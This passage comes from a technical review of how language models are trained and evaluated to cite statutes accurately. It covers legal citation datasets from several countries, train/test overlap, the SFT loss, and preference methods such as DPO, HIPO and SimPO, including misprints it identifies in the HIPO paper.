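In the deposit example, an expert would see Sections 31 and 58 side by side and reject the one on business premises. The work cost little, with annotators earning 5 baht (about $0.15) for marking the sections for one question and 10 baht for reviewing one answer. At those rates, both checks on Hu and colleagues' 12,149 question-first examples would have cost about $5,400. Chinese lawyers might well charge more than the law students, recent graduates and law-firm employees who did the Thai work.

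The marked sections can also serve as an answer key. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, 2025) put the ten sections that a search program ranked highest into each training prompt, then scored the model's citations against the sections the experts had marked. This trains the model to choose among plausible sections, as it must when it is used with a search program.

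Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, using 2,165 examples on the law of Bangladesh. Every training prompt contains the provision that governs the question, and many also contain four similar provisions as distractors. The researchers supplied the text because their small models, when answering from memory, repeatedly cited India's Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973 instead of Bangladesh's code of 1898. They checked the answers against the source law themselves but kept no record of each review, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the checking was.

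Other developers leave the decision to a model. Bashir and colleagues gave their reviewer model only the statute text to check each pair against, and it rejected any pair that was unanswerable, unsupported by the text or redundant. It kept 23,905 of 31,777 pairs. Most rejections were at levels 1 and 2, where near-identical questions were most common, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of how often the answers were wrong.

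The Canadian dataset *GRACE* has 1,915 examples from 272 federal acts and regulations. In one example, a foreign embassy buys a house for its diplomats, and the answer must defend the purchase. Section 4(1) of the act bans purchases by non-Canadians, but section 4(4) exempts foreign states that buy for diplomatic purposes. An answer that quoted only section 4(1) would pass the quotation check and still get the law wrong. The developers therefore had another model, GLM-5.2, judge a sample of answers against the full act on four criteria, including whether each answer dealt with all the governing provisions. GLM-5.2 had to work through the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, and to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. The developers removed the examples that failed but kept all those outside the sample. They also asked a Canadian legal expert to review some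 examples, but the expert did not finish in time for publication.

Court decisions are another source of real citations. Ovcharov took citations from 2,244 Ukrainian decisions from 2024, each citing at least three different provisions, and put them into fixed template sentences. Each text also has a second version with a false citation, for preference training. This method needs no annotators, and a court has used every correct citation. But template sentences are poor examples of how to answer a client's question.

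### Provisions that appear in both training and test

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, built a dataset from Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation. They split the two texts into 358 provisions. They then used a language model to turn the sections and subsections into natural questions, and treated the source provision as the correct citation for each question. This produced 2,148 pairs of questions and citations. The citations are real because each is the provision that the question was written from, although another provision might sometimes answer the question better.

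Asaria and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions by comparing pairs of neighbouring words. The similarity of two questions is the number of word pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either one. "How much notice must a landlord give to enter?" and "How much notice must a landlord give before entering?" share six of ten word pairs, so their similarity is 0.6. "Can my landlord just walk in?" shares no word pairs with either question, though it concerns the same rules.

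Removing near-duplicates is therefore not enough to make a test fair. The Ontario set has about six questions per provision. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the questions to training, a test question's provision will be missing from training only if the other five questions about it are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The model could do well by memorising that questions about landlords and entry go with a certain section number, and its score would not show how it handles provisions missing from training.

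Asaria and colleagues kept some statute sections out of training entirely so they could test on them. They used 1,473 pairs for training, 345 for an ordinary test and 330 for a test on the unseen sections. They also collected 27 real questions from tenant-law websites, but humans have not yet verified the citations. They ran only one model on the unseen sections, a later variant trained on a larger set of 2,645 pairs. It scored 0.31 out of 1, which they take as a sign that retrieval can supply provisions missing from training.

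The other datasets differ in how strictly they separate training from test:

| Dataset | What the developers kept apart | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, China | Sources of the civil-law questions | Provisions |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Thailand | Experts wrote the test questions by hand | All 21 laws in the test, and probably most sections |
| Mahadi and colleagues, Bangladesh | Identical questions | Provisions and reworded questions |
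| Asaria and colleagues, Ontario, unseen sections | Sections | The act and its defined terms |
| Bashir and colleagues, Germany | Sections | The codes and their defined terms |
| *GRACE*, Canada | Whole acts and regulations | Only what different acts have in common |

Splitting by act is the strictest method, because two sections of one act often depend on the same definitions. But splitting by section still rules out the simplest kind of memorising. Bashir and colleagues found a 20-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B on sections outside the training set, so memorising training answers about those sections cannot explain it.

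Hu and colleagues do not report separating the provisions in their training data from those in their test questions. The test questions refer to 835 provisions, and many of these are probably also in the training data, since the provision-first examples were meant to fill gaps in coverage. The civil test questions come from a law firm's telephone and online consultations, so they are unlikely to repeat training questions. The criminal test questions come from court judgments, and CAIL2018 was built for predicting judgments, so some cases could be in both the training and test sets.

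How much the overlap between training and test provisions matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model that answers from memory has to memorise section numbers, and testing it on provisions from its training data is a useful way to check whether it has. But the score does not show how well the model cites other provisions, for which it can rely only on what it learned before fine-tuning. For a model that receives statute text in its prompt, unseen provisions are the better test, because it could recall the section number of a familiar provision without reading the text.

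## Supervised fine-tuning and what it teaches

A developer who has training answers with real citations can use them directly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT could teach a model three things about citing law: the format of a citation, the content of the statutes, and the choice of a provision that fits the question. A model can learn one of these without the others. It may give a correctly formatted citation to "Section 58 of the Tenancy Act" when the rule is in Section 31, or quote Section 31 accurately in answer to a question that section doesn't cover.

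### One citation in the training loss

SFT adjusts the model to minimise a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here X is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the training answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Each token adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the loss, so a token with probability 1 adds nothing and an unlikely token adds a lot.

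In the previous section's example about a tenant's deposit, the training answer cites Section 31 of the invented Tenancy Act. Suppose the answer has 300 tokens, and the model gives "31" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 299 tokens a probability of 0.8. Then "31" adds 2.3 to the loss and the other tokens add 66.7, for a total of 69.0. If training raises the probability of "31" to 0.9, the loss falls by 2.2, or about 3%. Raising the probability of each other token from 0.8 to 0.806 lowers the loss by about the same amount. Training can therefore lower the loss substantially by improving the model's wording, even if the model still gets the section number wrong.

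Training pushes harder on unlikely tokens, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so "31" gets a push of 0.9 and each of the others 0.2. With enough passes over the example, the model will learn the number. But the formula doesn't account for how much an error matters to the reader, so a section number gets no stronger a push than an adjective of the same probability.

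SFT also trains the model to predict each token from correct preceding text. In the training data, the text of Section 31 always follows the words "Section 31". In use, the model continues from whatever section number it has just written, and it has had no training on what to do after a wrong one.

### A fourfold rise in correct quotations

Hu and colleagues applied SFT to two small open-weight models, GLM4 Chat 9B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They used LoRA and made two passes over the training examples, each taking about an hour on one A100 graphics processor. The table compares the results with those of larger models that did not receive this training and two earlier Chinese legal models, WisdomInterrogatory and LexiLaw. All the models answered the 1,988 Chinese test questions from memory. Relevance is a score from 0 to 10 that a language model gives to the cited statutes.

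| Model | NHSR | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 Chat 9B, untrained | 6.5% | 5.12 |
| GLM4 Chat 9B after SFT | 26.9% | 5.83 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B, untrained | 7.5% | 5.63 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B after SFT | 24.2% | 5.18 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | 18.1% | 5.44 |
| LexiLaw | 17.6% | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 6.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0% | 6.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 6.42 |

After two hours of inexpensive training, a model with 9 billion parameters quoted statutes correctly more often than GPT-4o, and five times as often as a model 45 times its size. The larger models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. About three quarters of the statutes that the fine-tuned models quoted still failed the test.

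Part of the gain probably comes from a change of format. Because NHSR counts paraphrased provisions as failures, a model that learns to recite provisions in full will score higher without knowing any more law. SFT clearly changed how the models write. GLM4's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. The increase may reflect the style of GPT-4-turbo, which wrote the training answers and also drafted the reference answers to the civil-law questions.

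Format can't be the whole explanation, because a model that recites a provision correctly must have stored its text and number. It is unclear whether SFT put them there or brought out what the model already had. Hu and colleagues could have tested this by telling the models without SFT to quote every provision word for word, but they report no such comparison.

The results give little evidence that SFT improved the choice of provision. Relevance rose by 0.71 for GLM4 and fell by 0.45 for Qwen2. GPT-4o-mini, which almost never quoted a statute correctly, scored higher on relevance than either fine-tuned model. The relevance scores before and after training are also hard to compare, because the judge compares a correctly quoted statute with the user's question but a hallucinated one with the reference provision. After SFT, the models hallucinated fewer statutes, so the judge compared more of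 them with the question, which may partly explain Qwen2's lower score.

### Why section numbers are hard to memorise

Nothing about the return of deposits suggests the number 31 rather than 58. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse arbitrary facts of this kind, with birthdays as their main example. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that when half the statements to be judged are true and half are randomly chosen errors, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at judging.

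Applied to an act with 300 sections, the argument runs as follows. Suppose the model has no information about which section covers deposits. It can't tell the true statement from the 299 false ones, so it misjudges about half of the statements in the easier task. Twice one half is one, so the model will almost always write a false number. (The exact bound subtracts two small corrections, one of which shrinks as false statements outnumber true ones.)

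A model can learn a fact that follows no pattern only if that fact appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The bound applies to the model before fine-tuning, and only if its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text reasonably well.

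Statutes differ from birthdays in two ways. First, some are cited far more often than others, as the Ukrainian court decisions showed. A model is therefore likely to cite the famous sections correctly and guess at the rest. Second, section numbers have some order, because legislatures put related rules next to each other. A model can learn that the rules on deposits are somewhere around Section 30 without learning which section contains which rule. Neighbouring sections also share much of their vocabulary, which makes them hard to tell apart. A wrong guess of Section 32 then looks plausible and passes a check that the section exists.

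### How well models recall statutes

*CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested recall directly. Its benchmark covers all 306 national statutes of China, including earlier versions, divided into 64,849 entries down to the level of subparagraphs. In one task, the model receives the name and version of a law and the exact text of a provision, and has to give the provision's number. The best of ten general models from early 2025, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%, but the next best, Qwen2.5-Max, reached only 24.1%. On average, accuracy for paragraphs was about a third of accuracy for articles.

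This is an easier position than that of a lawyer's client, who doesn't supply the text of the provision. The four best models all came from Chinese companies. Xu and colleagues suggest that size alone does not produce recall and that the models' developers may have repeated the statutes more often in the training data. DeepSeek-R1's errors included text mixed in from other articles, text from an outdated version, and correct text under the wrong number. Newer models may do much better, but the Thai leaderboard can't show this because its hallucination rates include only invented sections.

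Xu and colleagues did not test any model fine-tuned for law. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what SFT adds to recall. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 51,236 examples about Chinese labour law, making eight passes over the data in 22 days on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. They then asked the model to recite 3,165 provisions, such as Article 16 of the law on labour mediation and arbitration.

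They scored the recitations with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words or characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's text, recall is the same length divided by the length of the real text, and the score is their harmonic mean. ROUGE-L has the same weakness as the training loss. If the act says "The tenant must give 60 days' notice" and the model changes only "60" to "30", six of the seven words still match and the score is 0.86.

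The table shows three of the twelve tasks. The first and third use ROUGE-L. For the second, an OpenAI model graded the answers.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | Hunyuan-turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a named provision (3,165 items) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Cite the law from a court's findings of fact (600) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
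| Cite the one provision that fits a scenario (670) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

SFT nearly tripled the recitation score, so it probably taught the model some statute content. The model could have averaged 0.56 by reciting about half the provisions perfectly and failing on the others, or by garbling nearly all of them. A lawyer could use the first kind of model with a checker but would get little from the second. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo, which had no special training in labour law, recited better than the fine-tuned model.

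Lan and colleagues do not state whether the 3,165 provisions also appeared in the training examples. If they did, eight passes were not enough for the model to memorise them. Otherwise, the model must have already learned more of the text than its answers showed before training. On exam questions, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% for single-choice questions and from 48% to 95% for multiple-choice ones. But the questions come from public Chinese exams, and a perfect score from such a small model suggests that some of them were in the training data.

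### Choosing the right provision

The two lower rows of the table show how well the fine-tuned model chose the right provision. It did better than all 25 other models in the study when given a court's findings of fact, but only half as well as it had before training when given an invented scenario that fits exactly one provision.

Lan and colleagues think the score fell because the model gave short citations, while longer answers score higher on ROUGE-L. They may be right, but the reference answers contain the full text of the provision, and the training was supposed to teach the model to recite that text. The model may instead have recited the wrong provisions. A count of how often it named the right article would settle the question, but they report only ROUGE-L.

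The two tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. The court cases all come from Jiangsu Province and fall into 12 types of dispute, such as work injuries and unpaid wages. The fine-tuned model identified the type 99% of the time. Courts probably cite much the same provisions in most cases of one type, so a model that has learned the usual citations for work injuries can do fairly well without analyzing the facts closely. Each scenario depends on a single provision, so knowing the usual citations helps less.

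Xu and colleagues also found that a model can recall statutes well without being as good at choosing which ones apply. Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at naming articles, came seventh of ten when the models had to analyse 254 cases selected by China's Supreme People's Court. Across the ten models, article recall and case analysis had a correlation of 0.61. Knowing the statutes seems to help, but ten models are too few to say how much.

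Outside China, Asaria and colleagues found that SFT alone taught a model the format of Ontario citations, but the model still got section numbers wrong. They had only 27 real questions. In Thailand, SFT lowered some scores on tax questions. Bashir and colleagues' German experiment was more encouraging, since SFT helped even on unseen sections. However, it measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can have a wrong citation or none.

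There is good evidence that SFT teaches format. The evidence that it teaches statute content is moderate and rests mainly on one study, whose split between training and test data is unclear. The evidence that it teaches models which provision to cite is mixed.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

A developer might respond by adding more provisions and more training passes. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a drawback to this. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

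The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions about other facts peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, but its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% when half the training facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

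Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern in a simple equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown facts and the model learns them all, its accuracy therefore falls by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training. The proposed explanation is that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its earlier knowledge doesn't support.

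For a statute model, the equivalent would be that training on obscure sections of the Tenancy Act makes the model less reliable on the Criminal Code. The numbers may not carry over, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, with answers a few words long, and their test questions concerned facts outside the training set. A developer could instead train on a country's entire statute book, and users would then mostly ask about provisions the model had seen. The harm to other knowledge might be acceptable in that case if the model learned the provisions reliably, which the labour-law model did not.

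Other findings support parts of this account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned "Section 31" might likewise start to write 31 where it doesn't belong. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that is closer to legal practice. A model trained on answers written using retrieved text was less factual than one trained on answers that a pretrained model wrote without it. Hu and colleagues also trained on answers written using retrieved text, yet their models improved.

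One possible reason is that the models already half knew many of the provisions. In the PaLM experiment, training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave the best test accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Hu and colleagues made only two passes at a low learning rate, which is more likely to strengthen half-known provisions than to store new ones. They did not sort provisions by how well the models already knew them, so this explanation remains a guess.

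### Tying a text to its source

More passes over the statute book may also fail for another reason. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to cite documents from memory by title. They used encyclopedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They first pretrained the models further on the documents, then fine-tuned them on answers with citations.

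The simplest method adds each document's title at the end of its text. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way cited the right fictional document only 2.4% of the time. Huang and colleagues generated additional training text that links title and content in both directions. Some of it names a document and asks about its content, and the rest states facts from several documents and has the model name the source of each. Adding both kinds raised the figure to 24.4%.

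Repeating the simple training is not enough, as a further test using only the fictional documents shows. When Huang and colleagues ran more passes of it, the model's accuracy at naming a document's title from its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%. But its accuracy at naming the source of an answer it had written itself fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The model had learned to continue a familiar text with its title but could rarely use the title elsewhere. With the two-way training, it scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

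For statutes, two-way training would include questions like "What does Section 31 say about deposits?" and tenants' questions that the model must answer with the section number. Existing datasets mostly cover one direction each. The recitation task of Lan and colleagues trains a model to produce a provision's text from its number, and the provision-first examples of Hu and colleagues train it to identify the provision that applies to a client's problem. The method requires a lot of generated text, which in the main experiment was seven times as long as the original documents.

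The gains would probably be smaller for section numbers. A title usually indicates something about the content, and in preliminary tests by Huang and colleagues, models memorised titles better than numerical identifiers. The program also allowed the models to cite only titles that exist. A system that answers legal questions could apply the same restriction by blocking every section number that the named act doesn't contain. This would eliminate invented sections, but the system would instead cite real sections that may have nothing to do with the question.

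### Leaving out a doubtful citation

A model that can't learn every section number could at least omit the ones it doesn't know, but ordinary training and testing discourage this. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of naming the right section scores higher on average by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

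Legal benchmarks often work the same way. Lan and colleagues give no credit for a refusal and list their model's tendency to answer among its strengths. OpenAI's o1 came last at naming articles in tests by Xu and colleagues, partly because it often replied that it could not give the answer. Xu and colleagues plan to report such refusals separately. NHSR has the opposite bias, since it rewards leaving out doubtful quotations.

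SFT makes the problem worse if every training answer contains a confident citation. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the training answers that involved unfamiliar facts. If those answers gave section numbers, the model will give one too. It should also be possible to use this effect to teach restraint.

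Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% for the model trained without the replacement, which answered every question. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36% and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%, so the model lost about one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. Extended training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers it gave.

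Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct citation earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, a model should cite only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 0, as on most benchmarks, it should always cite. A lawyer who risks a fine for an invented statute might set c at 9, and the model should then cite only when that probability is above 90%.

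A model that reliably gets the act and the rule right, but not the section number, can leave out the number instead of answering "I don't know". To train this, a developer could ask the model each training question many times before fine-tuning and remove the section number from the training answer wherever the model never gets it right. The answer to the tenant would then give the Tenancy Act's 60-day deadline for the landlord to return the deposit and advise the tenant to look up the section. With 170 attempts per question, as in the PaLM experiment, sorting the 16,032 examples of Hu and colleagues would take about 2.7 million model responses, which is feasible for a small model. The developer would have to repeat the sorting for each new model, because models differ in which section numbers they get right.

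A test of this method on statutes would have to count both the false citations the model avoids and the correct ones it no longer gives. It would also have to check whether the model states the rule correctly, because a model can leave out a doubtful citation and still tell the tenant 30 days when the correct answer is 60.

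## Preference optimisation against the model's own false citations

SFT doesn't train a model on its own mistakes. In the deposit example, it uses a training answer that cites Section 31 of the Tenancy Act, not the model's own answer, which might cite Section 58. Training makes "31" more likely and leaves less probability for all other numbers, but it doesn't specifically penalise "58".

SFT can even make false answers more likely, because they share much of their wording with correct ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The probability of the model's wrong solutions also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones. Preference optimisation includes the wrong answer in the training data as an example of what not to write.

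### The loss for one pair

The standard method, DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example has a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β · [ log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here πθ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and πref is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference.

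Suppose the preferred answer cites Section 31, the rejected one cites Section 58, and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training then raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The preferred answer is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The difference in brackets is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is now about 0.47.

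The gradient from a pair is proportional to σ(−0.5), or 0.38 at this point, compared with 0.5 at the start. It shrinks further as the answers move apart, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet separated. With β at 0.5, the same movement would have brought the loss down to 0.08, and moving the answers further apart would have reduced it only slightly more.

DPO can target a citation much more precisely than SFT. If the preferred and rejected answers are identical up to the section number, the words before it contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out, so the gradient comes only from the number and the text after it. In SFT, the number makes up only a small part of the loss.

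But the loss depends only on how much the gap between the two answers' log probabilities has changed. If the preferred answer had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6, the loss would also be 0.47, although the correct citation would have become less likely. The false answer can also remain more likely than the correct one. If it started 10 nats ahead, it would still be 5 nats ahead after the training in the example. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO the preferred answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

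### HIPO step by step

Hu and colleagues followed SFT with a repeated form of DPO that they call Hard Sample-aware Iterative Direct Preference Optimization (HIPO). One round works like this:

1. The current model answers the training questions from memory. In the first round, this is the model after SFT.
2. A program checks the statutes in each answer with the test behind NHSR. It also measures how close the answer is in meaning to the preferred one, using a similarity score called BERTScore.
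3. The program drops a question if the answer contains no hallucinated statute and its similarity to the preferred answer is above a set threshold.
4. For every remaining question, the training answer from the SFT stage becomes the preferred answer and the model's own answer becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO plus a likelihood term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The model from the previous round serves as the reference.

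Hu and colleagues ran three rounds. Each pass over the data took about 3.5 hours, more than three times as long as in SFT. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes the general pattern, in which the current model helps to generate new pairs in each round and training on them produces the next model. The rejected answers therefore reflect the current model's mistakes. If the first round stops the model from citing Section 58 but it starts to cite Section 32, the second round includes a pair whose rejected answer cites Section 32.

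The filter is needed because the model's answers are sometimes correct. Without it, an answer that correctly quotes Section 31 would enter training as the rejected one, and DPO would make that answer less likely. The filter does not fully prevent this, because the program drops a question only if the answer passes both tests. A correct answer worded very differently from GPT-4-turbo's stays in as a rejected answer, and training on that pair mostly changes the model's style.

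### Why the preferred answer needs extra support

The full HIPO loss for one pair is

L = I(y⁻) · ( −log πθ(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| ) + L_DPO

where |y⁺| is the length of the preferred answer in tokens. Hu and colleagues describe I only as an indicator of hallucinated statutes in the rejected answer. It presumably equals 1 if there are any and 0 otherwise, which would switch off the likelihood term when the model's own citations were correct.

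The term is meant to stop the preferred answer from losing probability along with the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this loss likelihood displacement and produce it with a single question and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Their analysis shows that the effect grows with the similarity of the two answers' internal representations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both answers also lose probability on test questions.

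Displacement does little harm in ordinary conversation if the probability moves to a paraphrase. But Hu and colleagues point out that users of legal tools often want a provision recited word for word, so a paraphrase is not enough. Suppose the preferred answer quotes Section 31 with "60 days" and the rejected one has "30 days". Plain DPO could reduce its loss while making both answers less likely and "90 days" more likely. The likelihood term penalizes any drop in the probability of the correct text.

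In the mathematics experiment by Pang and colleagues, the preferred solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with an added likelihood term. After one round of training, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the term and 61.8% without it.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the term's weight is fixed while the push from DPO shrinks, so the term increasingly dominates training. It can then pull the model away from the reference model and cause overfitting. Training behaved well with a weight of 1, which HIPO uses, but badly with a weight of 10. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, they found that removing the pairs whose two answers were most alike worked better than adding the term.

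### Two misprints in the method

The pseudocode in the HIPO paper has the filter the wrong way round. It adds a question to the training set if the model's answer has no hallucinations, while the text excludes such questions. Implementing the pseudocode as written would train the model away from its correct answers.

The printed DPO term is also wrong. Standard DPO takes the logarithm of a ratio, log(πθ/πref), but Hu and colleagues print a ratio of logarithms, log πθ / log πref. Minimising the printed term would make the false answer more likely. Suppose, as in the example above, that both answers start with a log probability of −100, and training moves the preferred one to −98 and the rejected one to −103. The printed ratios are 0.98 and 1.03, so their difference is negative and the loss rises slightly when it should fall.

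Both are probably misprints. The loss closely follows one that Pang and colleagues published earlier in the correct form, and a model trained on either version as printed would be unlikely to improve as much as these models did.

### Results on Chinese law

The table shows results on the same test questions as for SFT, which the models again answer from memory. Hu and colleagues compare HIPO with plain DPO and with SimPO, an alternative by Meng and colleagues. All the preference methods start from the SFT model.

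| Training | GLM4 9B, NHSR | GLM4 9B, relevance | Qwen2 7B, NHSR | Qwen2 7B, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.9% | 5.83 | 24.2% | 5.18 |
| DPO | 28.7% | 6.90 | 24.7% | 5.76 |
| SimPO | 31.4% | 6.98 | 28.5% | 5.53 |
| HIPO, round 1 | 32.4% | 6.74 | 24.4% | 5.56 |
| HIPO, round 2 | 33.9% | 6.89 | 25.8% | 5.84 |
| HIPO, round 3 | 38.4% | 7.03 | 27.4% | 5.93 |

For GLM4, HIPO raised NHSR by 11.4 points over SFT, and one round of HIPO already outperformed plain DPO and SimPO. But more than 60% of the statutes the best model quoted were still wrong in some way.

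Relevance also improved, by 1.2 points for GLM4 and 0.75 for Qwen2. SFT had raised it for GLM4 but lowered it for Qwen2, so preference training may do more than SFT to help a model choose a fitting provision. Plain DPO produced most of the gain for GLM4, though part of that gain could come from the judge scoring hallucinated statutes differently.

For Qwen2, HIPO gained only 3.2 points and SimPO did slightly better. The SimPO loss is

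L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log πθ(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log πθ(y⁻|x) − γ )

SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two answers and requires the preferred one to lead by a margin that γ sets. This addresses the weakness described above, that DPO can lower its loss while the false answer remains more likely. Averaging also keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

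The 1.1-point gap between SimPO and HIPO on Qwen2 may be due to chance. If the answers quoted about one statute each, sampling error alone could produce a gap that large, and the paper gives only one result per method. It is safer to conclude that HIPO clearly helped one of the two models and that SimPO, a simpler method, did about as well on Qwen2.

Hu and colleagues write that performance tends to stabilise after the third round, but the NHSR figures don't show this. GLM4 gained 5.5, 1.5 and 4.4 points in successive rounds, and Qwen2 gained 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the gains shrank steadily over four rounds, from 17.5 points to 0.5. A fourth round might have helped the legal models, though Hu and colleagues warn that more rounds could damage other abilities. They chose the third round for their comparisons because it performed best, which may make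 HIPO look slightly better than it is.

### Which part of HIPO does the work

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured NHSR again. The full method on GLM4 scored 38.4%. Replacing the combined loss with plain DPO lowered the score to 32.9%, and training without the filter lowered it to 28.5%.

A third variant, labelled "without iteration", scored 26.9%. Its results are identical to the SFT model's on all five measures, so it omits the whole preference stage rather than just the repetition. The first round in the table, which scored 32.4%, is a better baseline for measuring what repetition adds. The second and third rounds together added 5.9 points.

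The filter seems to matter most, which is odd, because it can't have removed many questions at first. Only about a quarter of the statutes the SFT model quoted on the test questions were correct. Even if it did somewhat better on the questions it had trained on, most of those questions would have stayed in. One explanation is that pairs whose rejected answer is correct do a lot of damage, because they push the model directly away from citations it has learned. The number of questions left after each round would help test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

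No variant keeps the likelihood term but drops the rejected answers, which would amount to further SFT on the questions the model still gets wrong. HIPO trains the model on the preferred answers for three more rounds, after only two passes in the SFT stage, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone. The best evidence that rejected answers help comes from mathematics, where Pang and colleagues found that a model trained only on correct solutions solved 65.2% of the problems and one trained on pairs solved 73.1%. The benefit could be smaller for statutes, because citing a section from memory is mostly recall, while solving a mathematics problem takes reasoning.

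### Selecting and scoring with the same measure

Hu and colleagues use NHSR both to decide which questions stay in training and to score the finished model. The test questions are different from the training questions, so this isn't ordinary leakage of test data. But training pushes the model towards answers that score well on NHSR, including those that NHSR wrongly counts as correct.

If the model answers the deposit question with an accurate paraphrase of Section 31, NHSR counts the paraphrase as a hallucination. The question therefore stays in training, and HIPO makes the paraphrase less likely and the full text more likely. The model's NHSR then rises, even though it was already citing the right law. If the model instead cites a nonexistent Section 900 without quoting any text, the extraction step ignores the citation, so the program could drop the question as solved.

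The lawyers who validated NHSR judged answers from a mix of models. They might agree with NHSR less often on answers from a model that three rounds of training have adapted to it.

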